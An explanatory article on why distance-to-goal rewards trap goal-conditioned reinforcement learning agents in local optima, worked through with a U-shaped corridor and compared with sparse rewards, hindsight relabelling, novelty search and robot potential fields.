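# Local optima from distance-to-goal rewards in goal-conditioned agents

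## Goals, distances and sparse rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the task's designer assigns to what happens. Many tasks require the agent to reach a goal, such as moving a robot arm's gripper to a point in space or getting a simulated robot across a maze. Designers often reward the agent for being close to the goal, but where there are obstacles, the agent can get stuck at a spot that is near the goal in a straight line but far from it by any open path. Such a spot is a local optimum, meaning that every neighboring spot gives less reward, even though a much better one exists farther away.

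### The corridor

A U-shaped corridor can show the problem. It lies on a grid whose squares are named by column and row. The open squares run from (0,0) to (6,0), through (6,1), and back from (6,2) to (0,2). Squares (0,1) to (5,1) are wall. The agent starts at (3,0), marked S, and its goal is (0,2), marked G.

```
row 2    G  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 1    #  #  #  #  #  #  .
row 0    .  .  .  S  .  .  .
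column   0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The only route to the goal goes right, round the bend and back along the upper arm, and takes 11 steps. This U shape is standard. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, a test environment in which the agent pushes a ball through a maze, includes a U with arms three squares long.

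The agent's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are the four moves. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives:

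G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the only reward in the corridor is 1, on arrival at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the 11-step trip has a return of 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, while a wandering 31-step trip has a return of about 0.74, so the shorter trip has the higher return. With γ = 1, both trips have a return of 1. In Murphy's example of a straight five-cell corridor, an agent without discounting gets no guidance about which way to turn, because it can eventually reach the goal whichever way it sets off. With γ = 0, only a move that reaches the goal immediately has any value.

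### Goals and the test of success

A policy trained for one fixed goal is of little use when the goal moves. A goal-conditioned agent's policy, π(a | s, g), takes both the state and the goal as inputs, so one policy can serve many goals. In the corridor, an agent at (3,0) should go left if its goal is (0,0) and right if its goal is (0,2), although the two goals are only two squares apart.

Goals are usually simpler than states. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box or a puck. The state included the angle and velocity of every joint and the position, rotation and velocity of every object, but the goal was only the object's target position. Comparing a state with a goal requires a map m(s) from the state to the goal it achieves. For the robot arm, m(s) is the object's position. In the ball maze, the state has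 two numbers for position and two for velocity, and m keeps only the position. In the corridor, a state is already a position, so m(s) is simply s. In the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, a software interface for such tasks, the reward function receives the achieved goal and the desired goal as separate inputs.

With the map in place, success needs only a distance and a tolerance. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, count an episode as a success once

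d(s, g) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between goals, δ is the tolerance, and the map m is left implicit, so that d(s, g) stands for d(m(s), g). The distance is usually the ordinary straight-line one. The tolerance is half a metre in the ball maze, and 5 centimetres in the Farama Foundation's task of bringing a robot's gripper to a point. In the corridor a tolerance of half a square admits the goal square and no other.

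The simplest reward follows directly from the test:

r(s, g) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

This is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only when it reaches the goal. A common variant gives −1 for every step that ends short of the goal and 0 on arrival. Andrychowicz and colleagues use it, as does *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation. With this variant, the return is minus the number of steps that ended short, so faster trips get higher returns even without discounting. The shortest trip through the corridor has a return of −10.

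### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

A sparse reward takes almost no design work, because defining success also defines the reward. An agent can receive it only by completing the task, but an untrained agent hardly ever does.

The corridor's fifteen squares can be numbered along the route, from 0 at (0,0) to 14 at the goal. An agent that picks among the four moves at random hits a wall at least half the time, and from square k it needs an average of 2 × (14 × 15 − k(k + 1)) steps to reach the goal. From the start, where k = 3, the average is 396 steps, while the shortest route takes 11. The average grows roughly with the square of the corridor's length. Every reward is 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so it has no evidence that any move was better than another. If the episode limit is 50 steps, most early episodes end before the agent reaches the goal.

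Most tasks have far more states to explore than a corridor, where the agent can move only along one line. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a row of n switches, where each action flips one switch and the goal is a particular setting of the whole row. They argue that standard algorithms must fail with more than 40 switches, which already have about 1.1 trillion settings, because the agent will never receive any reward except −1. In their view, methods that push an agent towards unfamiliar states do not help, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to search.

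Even after the agent has reached the goal once, it still has to learn which earlier decisions were good, because the reward comes only at the end. At the start of the corridor, with γ = 0.99, a first step to the right leads to a return of 0.904 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. A first step to the left, which the agent then has to undo, leads to 0.886. The agent has to estimate returns accurately enough to detect this difference of 0.018, which would shrink to about 0.007 if the goal were 110 steps away. In *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, Zhang (2026) analyses this effect for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and shows in a simplified model of a distant goal that the gap in value between good and bad early decisions can become small relative to the error in the estimates.

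### The obvious reward

The success test already contains a distance, and that distance is available at every step. Using it as a reward therefore costs nothing extra. Trott and colleagues write the result as

r̃(s, g) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise.

A distance-to-goal reward rises as the measured distance between the agent's state and the goal falls. It is a form of reward shaping, which adds reward to a task to guide learning. An agent that has never reached the goal can learn from its first episode because its reward varies with where it ends up. The goal is still the state that earns the most reward, but this doesn't guarantee that learning will lead the agent there. Some kinds of shaping, notably potential-based shaping, guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but simply rewarding closeness does not.

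*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), presents distance as the usual answer to the sparseness of a yes-or-no goal reward. The Farama Foundation supplies its ball maze with either a sparse or a dense reward, and users select the dense one by adding "Dense" to the environment's name. The dense reward is the exponential of minus the straight-line distance to the goal in the maze, and minus the distance itself in the gripper task.

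### Close and reachable

Straight-line distance ignores walls. In the corridor, the start is 3.61 squares from the goal in a straight line (√(3² + 2²)) but 11 steps away by the only route. The square (0,0), at the closed end of the lower arm, is 2 squares from the goal in a straight line but 14 steps away by the route. An agent that walks from the start to (0,0) gets 1.61 squares closer to the goal in a straight line but three steps farther away by the route.

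| Square | Straight-line distance to the goal | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), closed end | 2.00 | 14 |
| (3,0), start | 3.61 | 11 |
| (6,0), before the bend | 6.32 | 8 |
| (6,1), in the bend | 6.08 | 7 |
| (6,2), after the bend | 6.00 | 6 |
| (3,2), upper arm | 3.00 | 3 |
| (0,2), goal | 0.00 | 0 |

The number of steps left falls by one with every move along the route, but the straight-line distance first climbs from 3.61 to 6.32 and does not drop below its starting value until the agent is at (3,2), eight steps into an 11-step trip. On the upper arm the two measures agree exactly, because nothing stands between the agent and the goal. They also agree over very short ranges almost anywhere, since a wall seldom fits within half a square or 5 centimetres. Straight-line distance can therefore be a sound test of success even though it is a poor measure of progress. With a tolerance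 of 2 squares, however, an agent at (0,0) would wrongly pass the test from the far side of the wall.

A maze can make the path between two points arbitrarily longer than the straight-line distance. In the Farama maze, whose arms are three squares long, the closed ends of the U are 2 squares apart in a straight line but 6 steps apart along the path. Arms of seven squares raise the path length to 14 steps, and arms of a hundred squares would raise it to 200, while the straight-line distance stays at 2 squares.

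The route distance, or geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest path that the obstacles allow. The temporal distance, also called reachability, is the number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. In the corridor the two are equal because each step covers one square, but the number of steps depends on which moves the agent has. If it could cut corners diagonally, its trip would take 9 steps instead of 11. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) computes reference distances for a U-shaped maze by dividing it into a grid and running a shortest-path search, once with the four moves used here and once with diagonal moves added.

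Temporal distance no longer matches route distance when movement is less simple. In the ball maze the agent applies forces, so a ball rolling away from the goal has to brake before it can come back, and it needs more time than a ball at rest on the same spot. Climbing a slope may take longer than coming down it, so the temporal distance can differ between the two directions. According to *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), obstacles, terrain and the agent's own capabilities determine how long a goal takes to reach. The agent's capabilities matter for any attempt to measure temporal distance from experience. The untrained agent in the corridor takes 396 steps on average to cover a distance of 11, so the times it records early in training depend as much on its lack of skill as on the corridor.

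### Agents with two levels

Some agents break long tasks into pieces, which are easier to handle, by using two policies. A high-level policy chooses a subgoal, or intermediate goal, and a goal-conditioned low-level policy picks the actions that lead there. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider field of such methods, hierarchical reinforcement learning. In one common arrangement, which Murphy describes as a manager and a worker, only the high-level policy receives the task reward, and the low-level policy is rewarded for reaching its subgoal. The designer must therefore decide how to reward the approach to each subgoal, and distance is again the easy choice. In the corridor, the high-level policy might choose (6,0), then (6,2), then the goal, which gives three straight legs of 3, 2 and 6 steps. If it first chose (3,2), which is two squares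 from the start through the wall, the low-level policy would need 8 steps to get there.

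## How a distance reward holds an agent short of its goal

In the corridor, an agent rewarded for closeness to the goal tends to learn to walk to (0,0), the closed end of the lower arm, and stay there. That square is a trap, meaning a state where learning settles that is close to the goal by the rewarded measure but many steps away from it.

### How the attempts gather at the closed end

Suppose each attempt, or rollout, lasts at most 20 steps, and the agent receives the distance-to-goal reward only at the end. The reward is 1 if the agent is at the goal, and otherwise minus its straight-line distance to the goal. Trott and colleagues reward most of their agents this way.

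An untrained agent moves at random. For some of the squares, the table shows how often a random attempt ends there, and how often that square is closer to the goal than where a second random attempt ends.

| Final square | Distance to the goal | Random attempts that end there | Chance of beating a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), closed end | 2.00 | 13.8% | 86% |
| (3,0), start | 3.61 | 13.6% | 44% |
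| (6,0), before the bend | 6.32 | 8.1% | 0% |
| (6,2), after the bend | 6.00 | 3.7% | 14% |
| (3,2), upper arm | 3.00 | 0.5% | 57% |
| (1,2), next to the goal | 1.00 | 0.07% | over 99% |
| (0,2), goal | 0.00 | 0.04% | over 99% |

The average score is about −3.85. An attempt that ends at (0,0) scores −2, well above average, and one that ends at (6,0) scores −6.32, the worst in the corridor. Yet an agent at (6,0) is six steps closer to the goal along the route than one at (0,0).

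Many learning algorithms compare each attempt with the policy's average result, then adjust the network to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Trott and colleagues use in their mazes, is one of these. In the lower arm, it makes moves to the left more likely and moves to the right less likely, so later attempts end further left on average and the average score rises. At first, an attempt that finishes where it started is slightly better than average, scoring −3.61 against −3.85. Once the average has risen to −3, the same attempt is worse than average, and the updates push the policy away from it too.

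Meanwhile, the agent visits the rest of the corridor less and less often. An untrained agent has a 1 in 64 chance of making three moves to the right in a row, enough to get from the start to the bend. If the updates have cut the chance of each move to the right to 5%, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 8,000.

An attempt scores better than −2 only if it ends at (1,2) or at the goal, because even (2,2) only ties with (0,0). The square (1,2) is ten steps from the start, on a path through (6,0), and about one random attempt in 900 reaches it in 20 steps. Longer arms make this harder, since only two squares score better than the closed end however long the arms are. Trott and colleagues note the same about the longest of their U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point earns less than the trap.

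They also offer, as a hypothesis, a formal account of why the updates favour attempts that end closer. Let φ(τ) be the probability that attempt τ ends closer to the goal than a second, independent attempt by the same policy. The last column of the table gives φ for the random policy. They replace the reward with 2φ(τ) − 1, which rises with the reward and runs from −1 to 1. With this replacement, learning makes an attempt more frequent when its value is positive and rarer when it is negative. For the random policy, the value is about 0.72 at (0,0) and −1 at (6,0). The replacement keeps the order of the rewards but not their size, so it describes the direction of the policy's drift better than its speed.

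### Stable optima and basins of attraction

Trott and colleagues define a local optimum by where a policy's attempts end, not as a point on a landscape of rewards, which is the usual meaning. Every policy produces a distribution of final states, and each update shifts that distribution. A local optimum is stable if there is a set of policies, called its basin of attraction, from which continued learning always makes the final states converge on it.

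In one illustration, an agent moves along a warped circular track and receives a reward based on its position after five steps. From its starting point, the direction that at first reduces the straight-line distance to the goal leads to a dead spot, where moving either way increases that distance. During training, the agent's final positions cluster around this spot and stay there. When the researchers added a hand-made bonus for keeping away from the spot, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, so the spot had been holding it back.

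A rough calculation shows where the basin ends in the corridor. Suppose that an agent which sets off to the right reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends, on average, 5 squares away from it. Its average score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5,

which is better than the −2 available at (0,0) only if p is above one half. The agent therefore has to be fairly good at the whole trip before the updates favour starting it. A policy that already completes the trip most of the time lies outside the basin, and further training improves it. An untrained policy, whose attempts reach the goal about once in 2,300 tries, lies well inside.

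For a goal-conditioned agent, the trap's location changes with the goal. If a high-level policy sends the agent from the start to the subgoal (3,2), directly across the wall, the start is the trap, because a step to either side raises the distance from 2 to 2.24. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of two-level agents that use straight-line distance, because a straight path to the subgoal rarely exists.

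### When the goal scores best and learning misses it

In the example so far, the reward ranks the outcomes correctly. The goal scores 1 and the trap scores −2, so the best policy is still to walk the route. The agent ends up in the trap only because learning changes its policy in small steps, and the small steps available from its current policy lead away from the best one.

Even potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, may not help the agent find that policy. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested this with an agent that had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through a single opening in a line of lava. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 area in front of it. The researchers trained ten agents with PPO for each reward. The agents succeeded in 76% of the final tests with the sparse reward alone, 61%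 with added shaping based on straight-line distance, and 93% with added shaping based on the length of the shortest open path. Three of the ten agents with straight-line shaping never learned the task, compared with one under the sparse reward and none under shortest-path shaping.

The gap between 76% and 61% is too small, with ten runs each, to show that straight-line shaping did harm. But it did not help, whereas shaping with the shortest-path distance did. Agents with straight-line shaping ran out of time without crossing the lava line in 23% of attempts, against 6% with shortest-path shaping, so finding the opening was the hard part. The barrier alone did not cause this difficulty. On the same grid with a wall in place of the lava, where a wrong step does not end the episode, the sparse reward gave nearly perfect results and straight-line shaping reached 97%.

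Khabibullaev and Dandekar also object to the earlier evidence. Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward once, at the end of the episode, so their agents' failures could come from the choice of distance or from how the reward was given. In the lava experiment, the two shaped rewards differed only in the distance they used. The result supports attributing the failures to the choice of distance, at least for an agent that sees a small part of the map and has no memory.

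### When waiting scores best

Many designers pay the distance at every step, and then the reward itself can favour the trap. Suppose that after each move the agent receives minus its distance to the goal, and that the episode ends on arrival with nothing more to pay. Going to (0,0) and waiting costs 2.83 for the first step, 2.24 for the second and 2 for every step after that, which adds up to 2T + 1.06 over an episode of T steps. The route costs

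4.47 + 5.39 + 6.32 + 6.08 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 43.26,

up to rounding, and the eleventh step, onto the goal, costs nothing. Which is cheaper depends on how long the agent would have to wait and how much it discounts the future.

| Setting | Cost of waiting at (0,0) | Cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no discount | 31.06 | 43.26 |
| 21 steps, no discount | 43.06 | 43.26 |
| 22 steps, no discount | 45.06 | 43.26 |
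| 50 steps, no discount | 101.06 | 43.26 |
| no step limit, γ = 0.9 | 21.0 | 30.6 |
| no step limit, γ = 0.95 | 41.1 | 36.3 |

For any episode of up to 21 steps, waiting is the best policy, although the agent could reach the goal in 11. Even a perfect learner would therefore go to (0,0) and stay there. Without a step limit, waiting is still best at a discount of 0.9, because most of its penalties come later and are heavily discounted, while the penalties for the detour past (6,0) come early. The two policies have equal returns at a discount of about 0.94.

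The episode length above which the detour beats waiting depends heavily on the size of the obstacle. If the arms were 101 squares long and the agent started in the middle of the lower one, the detour would take 152 steps and incur a total penalty of about 8,900. Waiting would incur a smaller penalty in any episode of up to about 3,900 steps. Longer arms increase both the number of steps on the detour and the distance to the goal at each step, so the detour's total penalty grows with the square of the arm length, while the penalty for waiting stays at 2 per step.

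*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) proves that a high enough discount factor γ removes this problem whenever the agent receives 1 per step in the goal region, receives at most some Δ below 1 per step elsewhere, and can stay in the goal region once it arrives. Outside the region, the agent can then collect at most Δ/(1 − γ). If it can reach the region in t steps, going there directly is worth at least γ^(t−1)/(1 − γ), so the goal is the better choice whenever γ^(t−1) is greater than Δ. If the corridor uses the exponential reward from the Farama Foundation's ball maze, Δ is 0.37, the reward at (1,2), and t is 11, so any discount factor above about 0.905 is enough.

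With a positive reward, it matters a great deal whether the agent can stay at the goal and keep collecting reward. If the episode ends on arrival, the agent collects 1 once, but standing next to the goal at (1,2) earns 0.37 at every step. With any discount factor above 0.63, the agent gains by delaying its arrival by one step, and the same is true at the next step. A negative reward removes this incentive because every extra step adds a penalty.

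Waiting short of the goal can give a higher total reward than reaching it only because the agent adds up its rewards. *To the Max* (2024), by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, replaces the sum with the largest reward the agent collects during the episode. The agent then gains nothing by staying at a local optimum it has already reached. A designer who keeps the sum has to choose the reward, discount and episode length so that they work together.

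A designer can check for this failure before training an agent by comparing the rewards along a known successful path with those along a path that stops in the suspected trap. If the trap scores higher, better exploration will not help, since an agent that explores more will only find the trap more reliably. If the goal scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, but the agent may still miss the goal in training. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, the route to the goal is clearly the better policy, but early attempts that go left score higher than early attempts that go right and fail in the bend.

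### Traps without walls

A distance reward can hold an agent short of its goal even without an obstacle. Trott and colleagues gave an agent a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, all off, and a picture to reproduce. The agent could walk from pixel to pixel or toggle the one it stood on, and the distance was the number of pixels that differed from the picture. The agent can reach the goal without the distance ever rising, because walking doesn't change the distance and it can toggle only the pixels that belong in the picture. The blank grid is therefore not a local optimum in the ordinary sense, since one correct toggle reduces the distance.

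The agents trained with PPO and the distance reward never made any progress. Early in training an agent toggles pixels almost at random, and on a blank grid most toggles are wrong. If the picture has 20 lit pixels out of 169, a random toggle has a 12% chance of lowering the distance by one and an 88% chance of raising it by one. Each toggle therefore raises the distance by 0.76 on average, and attempts with fewer toggles score better. The updates then make toggling rarer everywhere, including where it would have been right. Toggling improves the score on average only if the agent is right more than half the time, and the agent learns to leave the grid alone before it becomes that accurate.

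The same failure occurred in a second task by Trott and colleagues, in which an agent in the video game Minecraft had to copy a structure of at most 34 blocks in a space of 11 × 11 × 3 cells. The distance was the number of cells that differed from the target. A randomly placed block lands in a wrong cell more than nine times out of ten, and a block in a right cell must also be of the right type. With the plain distance reward, the agent stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. On both tasks, agents trained with the researchers' method, Sibling Rivalry, learned to build.

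A distance reward does work on a problem that looks the same, the row of switches used by Andrychowicz and colleagues. The starting and target settings there are both random, so about half of the switches are wrong at the start, and a random flip helps as often as it hurts. Every action also flips a switch, so the agent can't do nothing. It can only compare one flip with another, and the better flip gets a higher reward.

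Andrychowicz and colleagues tried replacing the sparse reward for a simulated robot arm with several rewards based on the distance from a box to its target. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. An arm that cannot yet control the box mostly pushes it the wrong way, and it can avoid the penalty for that by leaving the box alone.

How an algorithm explores also matters. Trott and colleagues report that DQN, which takes a random action some of the time, gradually learned the pixel task with a distance reward when it received the reward at every step, but never learned it when the reward came at the end of the episode. The random actions kept some toggles in its experience, and the reward at each step linked a change in distance to the toggle that caused it.

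### The same trap in robot control

Roboticists knew about these traps long before anyone trained neural networks with distance rewards. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, steered a robot arm with an artificial potential field, an imaginary landscape in which the goal is the lowest point and obstacles are steep hills. The robot always moves downhill. In its standard form the potential is

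U(x) = ½k·d(x, goal)² + ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²,

where ρ is the distance to the nearest point of an obstacle, ρ₀ is the range beyond which the second term is zero, and k and η set the strengths of the two terms. The first term pulls the robot towards the goal in a straight line. The second grows without limit as the robot approaches the obstacle's surface, and so prevents a collision.

In the corridor, such a robot would be pulled up and to the left from the start. The wall holds it down, so it slides left to the closed end, where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancel out. Khatib acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the robot can settle at a local minimum before reaching its goal, because the method uses only local information. He recommended combining it with a higher-level planner that sets intermediate goals, much like the two-level arrangement of later learning agents.

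Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe such traps as perhaps the best-known problem of potential field methods and give a U-shaped obstacle as an example. Their 125-kilogram robot moved at up to 0.8 metres per second. Simple rules for escaping a trap were likely to send it on a needlessly long path, so they had it monitor its progress and call a global path planner when it was stuck. They eventually abandoned potential fields for another method, stressing that a fast robot also begins to oscillate near obstacles and in narrow corridors.

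A distance measure with a local minimum away from the goal can trap both a robot that follows a potential field and a learning agent. The robot gets stuck on its first run, at a fixed place that software can detect when the robot stops making progress. The learning agent gets stuck over many attempts, as training builds the behavior into its policy.

The obvious cure is to design a measure without such low points. Rimon and Koditschek called this a navigation function. In Rimon and Koditschek (1990), *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, it is a smooth function that gives every free position of the robot a value from 0 to 1 and meets several conditions:

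- Its only minimum is at the goal.
- It takes its highest value everywhere on the edges of the obstacles, and only there.
- Its slope is bounded, so that the robot's motors never need unlimited force.
- Wherever else the landscape is level, it curves up or down in every direction, which rules out flat shelves.

A robot that moves downhill on such a landscape reaches the goal without a collision from almost every starting position. The exceptions arise because a landscape with obstacles usually has saddle points, which are shaped like mountain passes, and a robot that starts on a line leading exactly to one can stop there. Even a tiny push gets it moving again. Rimon and Koditschek state that no smooth controller that stays the same over time can do better.

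Koditschek had argued earlier, in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, that functions with a single minimum should exist for a bounded flat region whatever its fixed obstacles. Finding a formula for one is harder. *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992), by Rimon and Koditschek, gives a formula for a disc with smaller discs cut out of it, then extends it to more complicated shapes by a change of coordinates. Straightening the corridor is one such change. In the straightened corridor, every step along the route reduces the distance to the goal, and the closed end is the farthest point from the goal.

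*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes another construction, which uses harmonic functions, whose value at any point is the average of the values on a circle around it. Such a function cannot have a local minimum in open space, because the value there would be lower than the average around it.

All of these constructions require the designer to know the obstacles in advance. Rimon and Koditschek themselves call the assumption of perfect information unrealistic.

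## Distance rewards compared with sparse rewards

A designer who has no map of the obstacles can reward only success instead of distance to the goal. Experiments on whether a distance measure helps go back to at least 2011, and their results differ sharply from task to task.

### Searching a maze without a distance

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each network in a population makes one attempt and receives one score. The algorithm then copies the high-scoring networks with small random changes and discards low-scoring ones. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

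- The distance score was a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, much like the end-of-episode reward in the corridor.
- The novelty score ignored the goal. It was the average distance from the robot's final position to the nearest places where other robots had ended, so a robot scored well by ending somewhere new.
- The random score served as a control.

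| Maze | Runs | Solved with distance | Solved with novelty | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | not tested |

The medium maze has dead ends near the goal, but a robot can get closer to the goal than these by going only part of the way along the right route. Novelty search took 18,274 attempts on average to solve this maze, while evolving robots for closeness to the goal took 56,334. In the hard maze, as in the corridor, the robot must first pass through places much farther from the goal. Robots evolved for closeness collected in the dead ends.

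The random scores also show roughly how a sparse score would have done, because a sparse score is the same for every robot until one reaches the goal, so selection is random until then. Distance did clearly better than random scores in the medium maze and no better in the hard one.

In the corridor, novelty search would favour (0,0) only until a few attempts had ended there. After that, (6,0) would score higher, and then the squares beyond it. The corridor has only fifteen squares, so the goal would soon be the only new place left. With two outer walls gone, a robot could keep finding new places outside the maze without learning to get through it, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

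Lehman and Stanley also tried rewarding robots for ending at a new distance from the goal, rather than in a new place. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did worse than ordinary novelty search because two different places can be the same distance from the goal. In the corridor, (0,0) and (2,2) are both 2 squares from the goal, but one is 14 steps away and the other is 2. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search does not push for improvements to a solution after finding it, and suggest using an objective such as distance to improve it.

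### Relabelling failed attempts

In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues made sparse rewards much more useful with a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose an agent in the corridor sets out for (0,2) and ends at (6,0). It received −1 at every step, so the attempt contains no success to learn from. But the agent did reach (6,0), so the algorithm stores the attempt a second time with (6,0) as the goal, recalculates the rewards, and trains on both copies. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, practice at reaching (6,0) can help it reach squares farther along. Relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing a different goal.

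In the switch task from the first section, DQN alone could solve rows of up to 13 switches, and with relabelling it solved rows of up to 50. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and lift a box to a target in the air. They used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements, with a sparse reward. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it.

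The arm learned none of the three tasks with the distance rewards described in the previous section, with or without relabelling. The best of these rewards was minus the squared distance. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help. The distance rewards therefore did worse than a sparse reward with relabelling, though the sparse reward also failed without relabelling.

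Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the distance reward differs greatly from the test of success. In the pushing task, for example, an attempt succeeds if the box ends within 7 centimetres of its target. With distances in metres, the reward per step is −0.0064 when the box is 8 centimetres away and −0.0036 when it is 6 centimetres away. These rewards are almost the same, although only the closer position counts as a success. The other explanation is the penalty for clumsy pushes, mentioned earlier.

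They accept that shaping can work, because every problem has some reward that would make it easy. But they say that finding this reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task and may be no easier than programming the behavior directly.

Relabelling can only use goals that the agent has reached, so an arm that never lifts the box never produces an example with the box in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues got around this by starting half of the lifting attempts with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reports that without this start, relabelling with a sparse reward failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could learn without starting any attempts that way if some of the targets were on the table.

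### Faster learning and better final policies

On tasks without detours, distance rewards often speed up learning:

- *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) includes a test on two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a point. An existing method, ReBRAC, did much worse than the paper's new method with the sparse reward. Training ReBRAC with minus the distance to the target made the gap 3.6 times smaller.
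- In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation in an instrument that studies how crystals scatter radiation. A dense reward, which depended on the direction and size of each turn, trained it faster than −1 per step. Both versions included a bonus for reaching the target, and both reached the same final performance.
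- Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to reach for objects on a table. They used a distance reward, and also a substitute that needs no measured distance: the share of the camera image that the object fills, which grows as the camera approaches. Their system reached both familiar and new objects in 99% of attempts.

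Two of Shahriar's co-authors, Gautham Vasan and Rupam Mahmood, had earlier worked on a study that favoured sparse rewards. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to move its fingertip to a target, with nothing in the way. They compared three rewards, using the off-policy algorithm Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 30 runs for each:

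| Reward | Value at each step | End of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance | after 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 | when the fingertip stops in the target |

Agents learned fastest with the distance reward, and slowest and least evenly with the minimum-time reward. But by the end of training, the minimum-time agents reached a large target about three times as fast as the distance agents did, and a small target about twice as fast. With the small target, they even scored higher on the distance reward.

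The distance reward may not be the main reason for this difference. The contact reward is also sparse, yet agents trained with it did only about as well as the distance agents, or slightly better. Unlike the other two tasks, the minimum-time task penalizes every step and ends only when the arm comes to rest, which could explain much of the gap. On two physical robot arms, minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a dense reward based on the camera image.

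Vasan and colleagues also offer a way to predict whether sparse rewards will work. They counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps, and found that learning improved as this number rose. They judged about 10 times to be enough, which with their settings put a success in roughly one of every eight batches of training data. They then set the time limits on four physical robots with this rule in mind, and all four learned from camera images with a reward of only −1 per step.

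The time limit can greatly change the number of hits. In the corridor, an untrained agent with a 20-step limit makes 1,000 attempts in 20,000 steps and reaches the goal less than once on average. It reaches the goal about 11 times with a 50-step limit and about 50 times with no limit. A longer limit isn't always better, because an agent can waste a long attempt stuck somewhere useless. One of the physical arms averaged about 13 hits with limits of 75 or 150 steps, and 7.8 with a limit of 750.

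### One hard goal and no reward

Some tasks have detours and are also so hard that an untrained agent never succeeds. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) chose four such tasks in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. In three of them, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block into another bin, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or in 400,000 attempts at the maze.

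Their agent received no reward. It used contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick out, from a batch of states, the one that came later in the same attempt. The network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and a possible future state into another list, ψ(g). Their dot product, φ(s, a)·ψ(g), is the score, which is high when taking action a in state s makes the agent more likely than usual to reach g. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores. The agent pursued the single hard goal in every training attempt.

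The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It also did better than an agent that practised on goals people had chosen, ranging from easy to hard. SAC agents rarely reached the goal with a sparse reward, a sparse reward with relabelling, or a dense reward, which in the maze was based on distance.

Liu and colleagues checked that the SAC agents' reward rose during training, to make sure their implementation worked. A local optimum would let the reward rise without bringing success, but slow, ordinary progress could do the same. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the contrastive agent used a different learning algorithm.

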